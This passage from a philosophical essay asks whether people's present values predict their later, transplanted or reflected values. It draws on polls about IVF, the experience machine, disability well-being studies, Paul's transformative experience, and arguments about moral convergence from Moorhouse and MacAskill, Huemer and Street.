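Americans seem to be about as divided over destroying embryos as they were in 1978, when 45 per cent of the women in the Harris poll would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 40 per cent would not. In 2024, 49 per cent of Gallup's respondents thought it morally acceptable to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF, and 43 per cent thought it wrong. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that 4 in 10 adults neither favoured nor opposed a ban on destroying them. If many people object to destroying embryos in itself, the birth of healthy babies through IVF would not have answered their objection.

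IVF is therefore a rather poor example of attitudes reversing. Someone could have predicted from the polls of August 1978 that Americans would keep accepting IVF for married couples and arguing about embryos, and would have been right for 46 years. People also chose this example because they knew how it ended. By contrast, the inventor of lobotomy won a Nobel Prize in 1949, and within a few decades most people regarded the operation with horror.

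### The experience machine

IVF added one medical procedure to an otherwise familiar life. To consider how people judge a wholly unfamiliar life, philosophers usually turn to the experience machine, which Nozick described in 1974. Scientists could stimulate your brain so that you felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You could choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would think they were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought this showed that people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

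In a 2014 study, the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's case to students, and 84 per cent declined to connect to the machine. But some of them gave reasons that the description had ruled out, such as the chance that the machine would break down. People who reject a life partly because they can't stop imagining a fault in it are like the nurse who pictured a dark room.

Another possibility is that people simply prefer the life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking small groups of American students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along. He then asked whether they would stay or go back to reality.

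| What students learned about their real life | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

If everyone had a settled view about the importance of reality, the starting point would make no difference. Suppose that Weijers's and De Brigard's students were alike, and that each would always choose reality, always choose the machine, or stay wherever they started. The 84 per cent who refused to enter would then include both those who always choose reality and those who stay put, while the 54 per cent who left when they knew nothing about life outside would include only those who always choose reality. That leaves 30 per cent who would stay put and 16 per cent who would always choose the machine. These are rough figures from different samples, and some students may have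 stayed for fear of what they would find outside. Even so, they suggest that the refusal rate overstates how many people care about reality for its own sake, though it doesn't follow that few do.

Weijers tried to remove the influence of the starting point. He described a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in the real world without noticing the switches, and asked which life would be better for the stranger from now on. Neither answer got more than about 55 per cent. This result is hard to interpret, because people may be more willing to give a stranger a pleasant illusion than to accept one themselves, as parents are with children. To find out what the nurse values, an interviewer would have to ask her all of these questions, and would learn most from the reasons that recurred in all her answers.

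### The reversal test

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for the present state of affairs. In one experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered to let them swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had, although students who were instead given a choice between the two split almost equally.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in 2006. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence. If she thinks it would also be bad to reduce it, she is claiming that the present amount is about the best possible, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, her objection probably comes from status quo bias.

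Suppose people now spend two hours a day in simulated worlds, and the nurse thinks that either twenty hours or none would be worse. She might explain that two hours entertain people without crowding out their work and friends. That explanation passes the test. A forecaster can also use it to work out when her verdict should change, because it would no longer apply if the work and friends were in the simulation too.

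People can have good reasons to resist a change in either direction. A town that drives on the left would gain nothing by switching to the right, and the change would cause accidents. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test. In it, a chemical is about to enter the water supply and make everyone less intelligent, and doctors prevent this with a treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they are unless somebody undoes the treatment. Few people would want to undo it. Someone who would leave it in place but opposes the same treatment today can't be objecting to greater intelligence as such. She might still object to the risks of the treatment, which people in the story have already taken.

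The test works only for judgements about which outcome is better, and only when the thing being judged can be increased or decreased. It is little use for judging the first copy of a person's mind, since there is no opposite change to consider. It also can't show that an attachment is a mistake. A woman might want to keep her friends, but would have been just as keen to keep different ones if she had met them first. She is biased towards the status quo in Knetsch's sense, but on Cohen's and Scheffler's view she is just valuing what she has. Half of De Brigard's students turned down a millionaire's life in Monaco, and some of them may have done so because they didn't want to abandon people they loved, even after learning that those people were simulated.

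### What outsiders get wrong about altered lives

Psychologists can compare what people expect from a real change with what others feel after going through it. They can't make this comparison for an experience machine because the machine is hypothetical.

People often expect events to affect them more strongly, and for longer, than they do. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found in 1998 that assistant professors expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness for years, but academics who had been refused tenure in recent years were about as happy as those who had received it. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked students in California and the American Midwest how satisfied they were with their lives. The two groups were equally satisfied, but both expected Californians to be happier. When people compare two places, they think about what differs between them, such as the weather,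 and forget how little of an ordinary day those differences occupy. The nurse may have done this when she thought of simulated life as one long experience of being in a simulation, although its inhabitants would mostly be thinking about their work or their neighbours.

People make similar errors about illness. Jason Riis and his colleagues used hand-held computers to ask 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people about their mood at random moments during a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, though the healthy group had expected life on dialysis to be much worse.

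Health economists measure such gaps by asking how many years of life a person would give up to be well. Someone who considers ten years with a condition as good as eight years in full health rates the condition 0.8. Patients often rate their own condition higher than the public does. In a 1999 study by the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger, 54 per cent of people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

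People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and they often communicate only by moving their eyes. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and her colleagues reported a survey of people with the syndrome who belonged to a French patients' association. They asked them to rate their present well-being on a scale from −5, for the worst period of their lives before the illness, to +5, for the best. Of the 65 who gave a rating, 47 (72 per cent) counted as happy and 18 as unhappy. However, the researchers had written to 168 people. Ninety-one responded (54 per cent), and 26 of these left out the question about well-being.

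The share of the 168 who were happy could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if everyone who didn't answer was unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy. Very unhappy people may be less likely to join an association or fill in a form, and some may have died. Happiness and a wish to live also did not always go together in the answers. Seven per cent wanted euthanasia, but 58 per cent did not want doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped. The survey still shows that dozens of people were content with a life that many outsiders would call unbearable.

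People do not get used to everything. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and his colleagues asked 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. Their average was 2.96, against 3.82 in a comparison group, although writers often cite the study as if there had been no difference. The psychologist Richard Lucas later followed people in Germany and Britain from before they became disabled until years afterwards, and found large and lasting falls in life satisfaction. Outsiders usually exaggerate how bad a disability will feel, but it may still feel bad, so the direction of their error is easier to predict than its size.

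Patients may also use the scale differently from the public. A woman who has spent a year in hospital might rate a day without pain a 9, when she would once have rated it a 6. Her rating would then have risen more than her well-being. The gap between patients' ratings and the public's would come partly from this change in how patients use the scale and partly from the public's mistakes about how patients feel, and only those mistakes would be a reason to distrust outsiders.

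### Experiences that change the person who has them

A better forecast of feelings may not be enough if the experience also changes what the person wants. The philosopher L. A. Paul developed this problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She imagines a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say that life is wonderful now, and that you can't understand until you try. But they are vampires, and you would be judging the offer as a human. Her main example from ordinary life is having a first child. The argument runs roughly like this:

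1. To choose between two lives rationally, in the usual way, a person has to know how much she would value each.
2. How much she would value some experiences depends on what they are like, and she can't know that until she has had them.
3. Some of these experiences also change what she values.
4. So when an experience does both, she can't know beforehand how much she would value it, and she has to decide whether to judge it by her present values or by the ones it would give her.
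5. So she can't choose rationally in the usual way whether to have it.

The first premise leaves out many good reasons for choosing. The nurse could refuse to move to a simulated world because her father needs her at home, without knowing what the simulation is like. The second premise is plausible for the full character of an experience, but people can often rank two lives knowing much less, as with the year among friends and the year of toothache.

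Testimony helps too. If a thousand people like the nurse had moved and most were glad, she could learn something about her own prospects from them. Paul replies that such figures describe other people, and that someone who relied on them for the most important choices in her life would be treating herself as a stranger. This objection has little force against a forecaster, who already treats her as a stranger. He can predict that parents will love their children without knowing what it is like to be a parent. But he can't use testimony to forecast the most radical changes, because no one has lived through them yet.

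The philosopher Richard Pettigrew answers Paul within the ordinary theory of choice. A person who doesn't know how much she will value an experience can assign probabilities to the different amounts, as she does with any other uncertainty. She can then give some weight to both her present values and those she may come to have. A higher-order preference, which is a preference about her own preferences, can help her decide how much weight to give each.

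Suppose 70 per cent of people who move to a simulated world later rate it 20 points better than the life they left, and 30 per cent rate it 10 points worse. The average is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10, which is 11. The nurse now rates the move at −15. If w is the weight she gives to her future values, the move is worth

11w − 15(1 − w) = 26w − 15,

which is positive when w is more than about 0.58. She should go if she gives her future values a weight of 0.6, and stay if she gives them a weight of 0.5.

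She can use this calculation to choose in an orderly way, but the result depends heavily on w. She might set it high if she hopes to become more open to new things, or low if she fears losing her present character. The move could change this higher-order preference as well. The calculation also assumes that a point means the same to her before and after the move, which the hospital patient's 9 gave us reason to doubt. Paul suggests that people should sometimes choose an experience to find out who they would become. Someone who chose for that reason would be acting on curiosity, a present value that is almost no help in predicting what she would come to value.

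### Whether the later verdict deserves more weight

Someone who has lived a way of life knows more about it than someone who has only imagined it. On this basis, John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century that people well acquainted with two pleasures should judge which is better. By that standard, inhabitants of a simulated world who grew up elsewhere would be better judges than the nurse, but those who had never left it would not.

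Even people who have known both lives may disagree, depending on which one they are living now. Surgeons can sometimes reverse a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and their colleagues found in 2006 that former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, and about as low as members of the public who had never had one. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or current patients may be making the best of things. Both groups satisfied Mill's condition, so we can't use it to decide which to believe.

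The suspicion that current patients are making the best of things is old. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in 1983 to describe adaptive preferences, which form when people, without noticing, stop wanting what they can't have. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the Stoic knows and approves of what she is doing.

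The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta that asked widows and widowers about their health in 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of the widows said so, although they were one of the most deprived groups in the country. The widows had presumably learned to expect so little that they didn't think of their condition as poor health. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water and did not complain about it. They began to demand better conditions after a government programme brought them together to discuss their lives.

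If contentment can come from such adjustment, the later verdict of people in a simulated world may be no more reliable than the widows' answers. But almost everyone's preferences adjust to what is possible. Few people are miserable because they can't fly, and nobody considers their contentment a problem. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that the idea of adaptive preferences makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say that their lives are good. A wheelchair user and a Bengali widow have both adjusted to something that outsiders consider a loss, and both are content, so the adjustment alone can't show that only the widow is mistaken.

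Nussbaum separates such cases with a list of things everyone should be able to do or have, including bodily health, friendship and control over one's surroundings. The widow lacks some of these, whatever she says. This approach is reasonable for public policy but much less useful for deciding whether present values would survive a radical change. If the list includes contact with the physical world because people now value it, then the inhabitants of simulated worlds will count as deprived, however carefully they have thought about their lives. We would then be using the nurse's values to decide whose evidence against those values counts.

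Elster's account suggests a test that depends less on such a list. A preference that formed only because an option was missing should weaken when the option becomes available. If someone lowered the vine and the fox ate the grapes, that would show he never really disliked them. The women in southern India faced a similar test when they learned that a better water supply was possible. Applying the test to a simulated world would mean offering its inhabitants a comfortable life outside and seeing how many took it.

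The results would still need interpretation, because people who had spent forty years in a simulation might decline to leave only for lack of skills or friends outside, as a novice might decline a concert that a practised listener would enjoy. A long trial outside, with help settling in, would be more informative than a single offer. But the trial might itself change what they valued, and a forecaster would then have to choose between two verdicts that were both based on experience, as with the colostomies. As with the graduates of the course that ended their concern for strangers, a forecaster can't settle the matter just by accepting the later verdict.

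### Ways of life that are real options

Bernard Williams doubted that every way of life could be put to a person for her approval. His 1970s essay *The Truth in Relativism* distinguishes real confrontations between outlooks from notional ones. A confrontation is real for a group of people if they could go over to the other outlook. They would have to be able to live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale, and to make sense of the change by comparing the two outlooks. Otherwise, the confrontation is notional.

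The life of a medieval samurai is Williams's best-known example of an outlook that is no longer a real option. A modern office worker could buy a sword and study the codes of honour, but she would have no lord to serve and no society in which her conduct would have the meaning it had for a samurai. She can understand the outlook and describe how it differs from hers, but Williams thought she would add very little by calling it right or wrong, because no question about how anyone should live depended on the answer. He later made a partial exception for justice, which people may want to apply even to remote societies.

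The relation need not hold in both directions. People in a traditional farming society might be able to take up industrial life, as many have, but their great-grandchildren could not return to the old outlook even if they bought the land back. They would know too much about the alternatives to accept their rank without question. A radical change may therefore be a real option for the people who face it but irreversible for later generations, who could judge the old values only from a distance.

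The nurse's verdict on simulated worlds is mostly notional, since nobody can yet live as she is asked to imagine. On Williams's view, she has not had to decide whether to live by the inhabitants' outlook, though she isn't exactly mistaken about it. People often discover what they care about only when they have to make such a decision. If the technology arrived in stages, her grandchildren might face a real choice, with some idea of what they would be giving up. Their answers would be better evidence than hers of the transplanted values of people raised outside the simulation. By then, though, they would probably have spent much of their lives in partly simulated surroundings, and their values might already have begun to shift.

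Williams was writing about whole outlooks, but the distinction also helps with single technologies. In August 1978 IVF was much closer to a real option for some Americans than for others. Among the women in the Harris poll who planned to have children, 66 per cent approved of it and 62 per cent would have considered using it. Among women aged 50 and over, who could hardly have used it, 40 per cent approved. The younger women may have thought harder because they might need it, or their hopes may have made them less critical. They also belonged to a different generation, with different views on sex and religion. But a forecaster who relied on the answers of women planning to have children would have come closer to the opinion of 2024 than one who relied on those of the older women.

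## Whether different people's values would converge on a common core

Women who hoped to have children and women over fifty gave different verdicts on IVF in 1978, though most of them presumably wanted much the same things, such as healthy children and happy marriages. If everyone shares a core of values like these, a forecaster might be able to predict the core even when people's verdicts mislead him. The argument runs roughly like this:

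1. People all over the world agree on the value of such things as health, kindness and fairness.
2. They agree because they have the same final values.
3. Those final values would survive reflection.
4. They would also survive radically new conditions.
5. So present values predict a common core of later, transplanted and reflected values.

The nurse and the inhabitants of simulated worlds could then disagree about how to live and still care about the same things. Psychologists and anthropologists have collected a good deal of evidence that people agree widely today, but much less about why they agree and whether the agreement would last.

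### Evidence of shared values

In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared the value priorities of teachers in 56 countries, students in 54 and roughly representative samples in 13. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83 per cent of the samples, the order of priorities correlated at 0.8 or more with the order for all countries together.

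Teachers and students are more alike than the general populations of the 56 countries, since all of them have spent years in school. They also rated a list of values that Schwartz had written, so they could not add any he had left out. In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz analysed surveys from 20 European countries and could reliably tell apart only seven of the ten values.

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) looked at a much wider range of societies. They theorise that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, which implies that people everywhere will approve of helping relatives, helping their group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies and found 962 judgements of such behaviour, 961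 of them favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of his victim.

They searched only for these seven kinds of behaviour, so they could not tell how much of a society's morality consisted of other rules, such as those about food or sex. Some of the seven were also missing from the accounts of many societies, perhaps because the people there did not care about them or because the ethnographer did not ask.

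The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues originally proposed in their moral foundations theory that evolution prepared everyone to have moral intuitions about five things: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, culture then develops some of these more than others. In a 2009 study, American liberals gave most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighted all five more equally. Much of the early evidence came from people who had chosen to visit a research website. When Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested a short version of the questionnaire in 27 countries in 2020, the answers did not group into the five foundations as the theory predicted.

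### What agreement on a broad value leaves open

In 2023 Haidt and his colleagues revised the questionnaire with data from 25 populations and divided fairness into equality and proportionality. Suppose two bakers earn £900 together, one working twenty hours and the other ten. An equal split gives each of them £450, while a proportional split gives the first £600 and the second £300. Both bakers could sincerely tell a pollster that fairness matters a great deal and still disagree about how to divide the money.

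People can also agree on a value and disagree about whom it covers. Curry and his colleagues found that people approve of helping their group, but a raider who shares stolen cattle with his village helps his group by harming people outside it. In a simulated world, people might have to decide whether their group includes software minds, or ten copies of the same neighbour.

People can also disagree about how to rank the values they share. An official with one job to give may have to choose between her cousin and a better-qualified stranger. Nearly everyone would agree that she should help her relatives and that she should be fair, but they might disagree about which matters more here. People could agree that all seven kinds of behaviour in Curry's study are good and still rank them in any of 5,040 ways.

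Curry's theory is also a reason to doubt that the agreement would survive new conditions. If people respect one another's possessions because this prevents fights over scarce things, they may care less about possession where anyone can freely copy anything. A forecaster who accepted the theory would try to work out what cooperation problems the inhabitants of simulated worlds will have, and would rely less on what people approve of now.

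### Agreement about useful things

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider present agreement weak evidence of what people would agree on later. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches how advanced AI may shape the future, they write that even in favourable circumstances they think it unlikely that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to pursue it.

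One of their reasons is that people mostly agree about things that are useful for many purposes, such as health, wealth and autonomy. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, wants to cure a painful disease. So does someone who thinks that satisfying people's preferences is what matters. Suppose both value the cure at 10. Once there are no diseases left to cure, the hedonist might want to give people lives of continuous, undifferentiated bliss, which she values at 100. But people in that state might have hardly any preferences left to satisfy, so the other person might value it at 1.

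Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two such people listing the improvements they want in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, but the two people could eventually run out of improvements they both want. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a disagreement of this kind between two groups. Both want to prevent an obvious catastrophe from AI, but one group thinks a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, while the other thinks it must be radically different, perhaps with other beings in our place.

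A value can also be easier to forecast because it is useful. A monastery and a mining company have very different aims, but both need their members to keep promises and leave one another's tools alone. A forecaster who knew nothing about a future community's final values could still reasonably expect it to have rules of this kind, as long as its members depended on one another and could harm one another. This prediction would rest on the members' circumstances, and they might share none of our final values.

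Social pressure can produce agreement too. People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, which makes the role of pressure hard to detect in a survey. But sincere disapproval can last after the pressure has gone, so a value that began this way isn't necessarily fragile.

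### Reflection as a walk from a shared start

People may also agree because they have reflected so little. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres can't be more than 20 metres apart, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

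In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest modelling reflection as a random walk, in which each person's changes of view are independent of everyone else's. Suppose two people start from the same point, and every step has length 1 and a random direction. After n steps, each person is typically √n from the start, and the two are typically √(2n) apart (both are root-mean-square averages). These distances are 10 and about 14 after 100 steps, and 100 and about 141 after 10,000 steps. If reflection works like this, people agree today mainly because reflection hasn't yet changed anyone's views very much.

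The model gives a different result if something pulls everyone towards the same point, called an attractor. Suppose each person repeatedly moves a tenth of the way towards the attractor, then takes a random step of length 1. The typical gap between two people settles at about 3.2, wherever they started. A moral truth could be an attractor if people could recognise it. A shared habit of reasoning, such as treating like cases alike, might have a similar effect.

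Even if there were an attractor, the nurse's present values might be of little use for predicting her reflected values, because people might end up with the same values wherever they started. A forecaster would then have to locate the attractor another way, for example by checking whether people with very different values move in the same direction when they reflect.

People may also change their minds together, because they read the same books and correct the same mistakes. If any two people's steps have a correlation of 0.5, they are typically 10 apart after 100 steps instead of 14, but each is still typically 10 from the start. With a correlation of 1, they would agree perfectly and all end up equally far from their present values.

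Present values would be the best guide if people's views changed by smaller and smaller amounts as they reflected. If each change were half the size of the one before, for example, a person's views would never move twice as far from where they started as the first change took them. People would then keep most of their present agreements and disagreements.

There is only slight evidence about which model is closest. The Democrats and Republicans in Dallas mostly moved closer together, which doesn't look like independent wandering, though they had all read the same briefing papers. Philosophers have reflected for much longer, and when David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them in 2020, about 77 per cent said they would refuse to enter the experience machine and 13 per cent said they would enter. They agreed much less about theory, dividing fairly evenly among three families of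 ethical theory, which base right action on consequences, duties or virtues. Their agreement about the experience machine may partly reflect the fact that many of them studied the same texts and live in similar societies.

### Liberal trends as the discovery of moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If people have some ability to recognise such truths, different societies should slowly come to agree on them, as astronomers in different countries agree about the age of the Earth. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that societies are already converging in this way.

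Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's yearly murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3. Aristotle approved of waging war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. No government in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, whereas about half the world's countries were democracies when Huemer wrote. He doubts that these changes are random drift, because they fit one coherent outlook, have continued in the same direction for centuries and have affected nearly every society.

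Huemer also proposes a mechanism in which some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's moral errors, but rarely see far beyond its norms. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for people of other religions but thought that nobody should tolerate atheists. Once a society had accepted Locke's view, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are on average more rational than their opponents and more often hold influential positions. On this account, each generation would move a little closer to the moral truth.

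The philosopher Michael Smith similarly argues that because moral debate has tended to produce agreement, fully rational people would probably come to agree on moral questions. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that people's views can also converge for reasons unrelated to the merits of the arguments, so a realist needs separate evidence that they converged for the right reasons. Such evidence is hard to find because the societies in Huemer's data influenced one another. Britain pressed other countries to abandon the slave trade, independence movements copied each other, and governments negotiated declarations of human rights together after the Second World War.

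Wealth and security might also have made people more liberal. Huemer objects that past aristocrats were rich and secure but were usually the ones oppressing everybody else. The blog post *Testing Moral Progress* suggests that people in industrial societies are returning to the values of foragers as they grow richer. On Morris's account, such a return would fit the growing rejection of hierarchy but not the growing rejection of violence, since foragers accepted violence in some disputes. The book *Moral Teleology* credits moral progress to cultural evolution and argues that realism can't account for it. No single explanation seems to cover all the changes, which is a point in Huemer's favour, but several causes reinforcing one another could have produced them without any moral truth.

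The trend may also depend on conditions that a radical change would remove. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal societies may have prospered because their values suited a modern economy, an advantage that could disappear if human labour lost its economic value. They add that oppressed groups won many past reforms by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. Somebody could also design minds that enjoy servitude and never complain.

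Even if Huemer is right, a forecaster should rely more on the direction in which values have been changing than on what people value now. A European in 1300 who projected his own values forward would have expected his descendants to approve of torture. Huemer thinks the process is unfinished, so some present convictions may be as mistaken as Locke's view of atheists.

### Values that evolution supplied

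The philosopher Sharon Street explains moral agreement without moral truths. In a 2006 article she argues that natural selection strongly shaped our basic evaluative tendencies, such as caring about our own children. If this influence had nothing to do with objective truths about value, our values would come close to those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist might answer that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truths. Street thinks it is simpler to suppose that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring was objectively good. She concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it. Shafer-Landau notes in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* that she targets realism about all value, not just about morality.

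If Street is right, human beings might agree because they share ancestors, and creatures with a different history might not agree with them at all. Huemer points out that evolution can't explain the spread of liberal values, since racial segregation in the United States lost its legal and social standing far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Street can accept this, because she claims that evolution supplied the starting points and allows that culture and reflection have changed them a great deal since.

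Street also denies that reflection would correct every strange starting point. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday, which Parfit thought clearly irrational. Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) separates two versions of the case. In one, the man starts to care when Tuesday arrives and regrets having booked a painful operation for that day, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict. In the other, he is just as indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street thinks this second man is extremely odd but need not be making any mistake. She takes the same view of the philosopher Allan Gibbard's perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer.

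If such people are possible, consistency and full information aren't enough to bring every mind to the same values. But hardly any real people resemble them. Reflection might still produce considerable agreement among people who start out hating pain and loving their children, so the examples are stronger evidence against convergence among all possible minds than against a common core of human values.

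### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours, but that its conscience might differ from ours. If people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

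Many readers disliked the suggestion. The Darwin Correspondence Project records that *The Times* condemned Darwin's theory for undermining the foundations of social order. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that general acceptance of the theory would end virtue. Darwin answered that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so weak. Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls.

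Sidgwick's objection depends on why the worker bees kill their brothers. If they only wanted to save honey, an intelligent bee would see that the hive could raise fewer brothers instead. But if she valued the killing for its own sake, more intelligence might only help her do it efficiently. Darwin's reply is also incomplete, since what people did when food was short doesn't show what they would have endorsed after reflection.

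The hive-bee example is easier to apply to our descendants' values than to those of present-day humans raised in a different society. A girl born today and brought up in a human society organised like a hive would still have human instincts, and might love her brothers and hate her duty to kill them. Her descendants might lose those instincts after thousands of generations of selection, or much sooner if someone deliberately altered them. The example is therefore a warning mainly about changes to human nature itself.

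Like us, Darwin's bees would care about their community and feel remorse when they neglected it, and they would agree with the people in Curry's 60 societies that one should help one's group. A core this general might survive almost any change that left people social, but it wouldn't rule out killing one's brothers, which the bees would consider a duty.

### Convergence with and without moral truths

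MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that widespread convergence in values is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. MacAskill was surprised by how many people, including some who doubt that such truths exist, think even a single ruler of the world would have a good chance of reaching a nearly ideal future.

If moral truths exist, they may be very far from what people want. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people might then avoid learning moral truths that would lead them to give up too much, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can hold a moral belief without being moved by it. If so, people might all agree that they ought to give to charity and still keep their money.

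A moral realist who trusts intuitions, as Huemer does, should expect the moral truth to include some familiar convictions, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. Intuitions are his evidence for moral truths, so if the truth were alien in every respect, he would have no good reason to think he had found any of it. The truth might still require things on other matters that hardly anyone would be willing to do.

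If there are no such truths, each person's reflected values depend on their own attitudes and how they choose to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people would then face too many open questions to answer them all the same way. Two people who decided that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, which can greatly affect the values they reach, as it did in the case of the nurse's two equilibria.

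Suppose there are 20 such questions, and two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. They have only about a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all 20, but on average they agree on 18. Moorhouse and MacAskill need nearly complete agreement because they think the best futures are a very narrow target, so one wrong answer could lose most of the possible value. The argument for a common core requires much less agreement, since two people who agreed on 18 questions would share a substantial core.

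Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, because shared human preferences are too weak to single out one exact future. They think that either almost nobody would converge, or something about the world would lead even very different kinds of mind to the same values. Their view is reasonable for exact agreement, but humans seem quite likely to converge on a modest core, since they have similar bodies, long childhoods and a need for one another.

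Avoiding pain is probably the best candidate for a common core. In another footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether even people who reject moral truths might converge on seeking the most attractive states and avoiding the most aversive ones. They answer that many people value hard exercise and sad films, and Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a puzzle and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality. These examples cast doubt on agreement about the best experiences, but less so about the worst, because few people who enjoy a hard run would want agony that brought them nothing.

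Some readers of the essay expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, which would bring their aims closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this as a reason for convergence, but they compare the readers' expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be his best friend forever. Both people may change so much that neither cares about the other's new aims.

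### Disagreements about facts

Many apparent moral disagreements, including some about euthanasia, are about facts, so better information could bring people's moral judgments closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this and expect highly capable AI advisers to correct many factual errors and mistakes in reasoning.

But factual errors can also hide disagreement. The nurse and her neighbour might both condemn simulated worlds because they think the inhabitants are lonely. If they learned that the inhabitants had plenty of friends, the neighbour might drop her objection, while the nurse might still object because she had cared about contact with the physical world all along. It is hard to predict whether correcting all of humanity's factual errors would create more agreement than it destroyed.

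People may also decline to follow advice that would change their values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying his partner a birthday present. He suspects that after countless years of reflection he would no longer think his partner deserved special treatment, but he would probably buy the present anyway. They also note that politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. If most people used AI advisers this way, their present values would predict their later values fairly well, but people who disagreed about final values at the start would still disagree.

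## Attempts to forecast changes in values

One way to test whether present values predict later ones is to check old forecasts of how values would change. Few such forecasts exist, and most lack the dates and quantities that would make them easy to score.

### American values in the year 2000

The most ambitious attempt began at the University of Pittsburgh in 1965, when the philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher gathered philosophers, economists and sociologists to study how technology would affect American values. They published the results in 1969 as *Values and the Future*. Stan Abraham's 1971 review in *Reason* lists 20 developments that the group thought likely by 2000. Of these, Americans had better fertility control, more automation and wide-band communications by then, but not weather control, household robots or a 100-year life span.

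A forecast of this kind can therefore be wrong about the technology or about its effect on values. If a forecaster is right about 60 per cent of the technologies, and right about the effect on values for 70 per cent of those, only 42 per cent of the predictions will come true for the reasons given.

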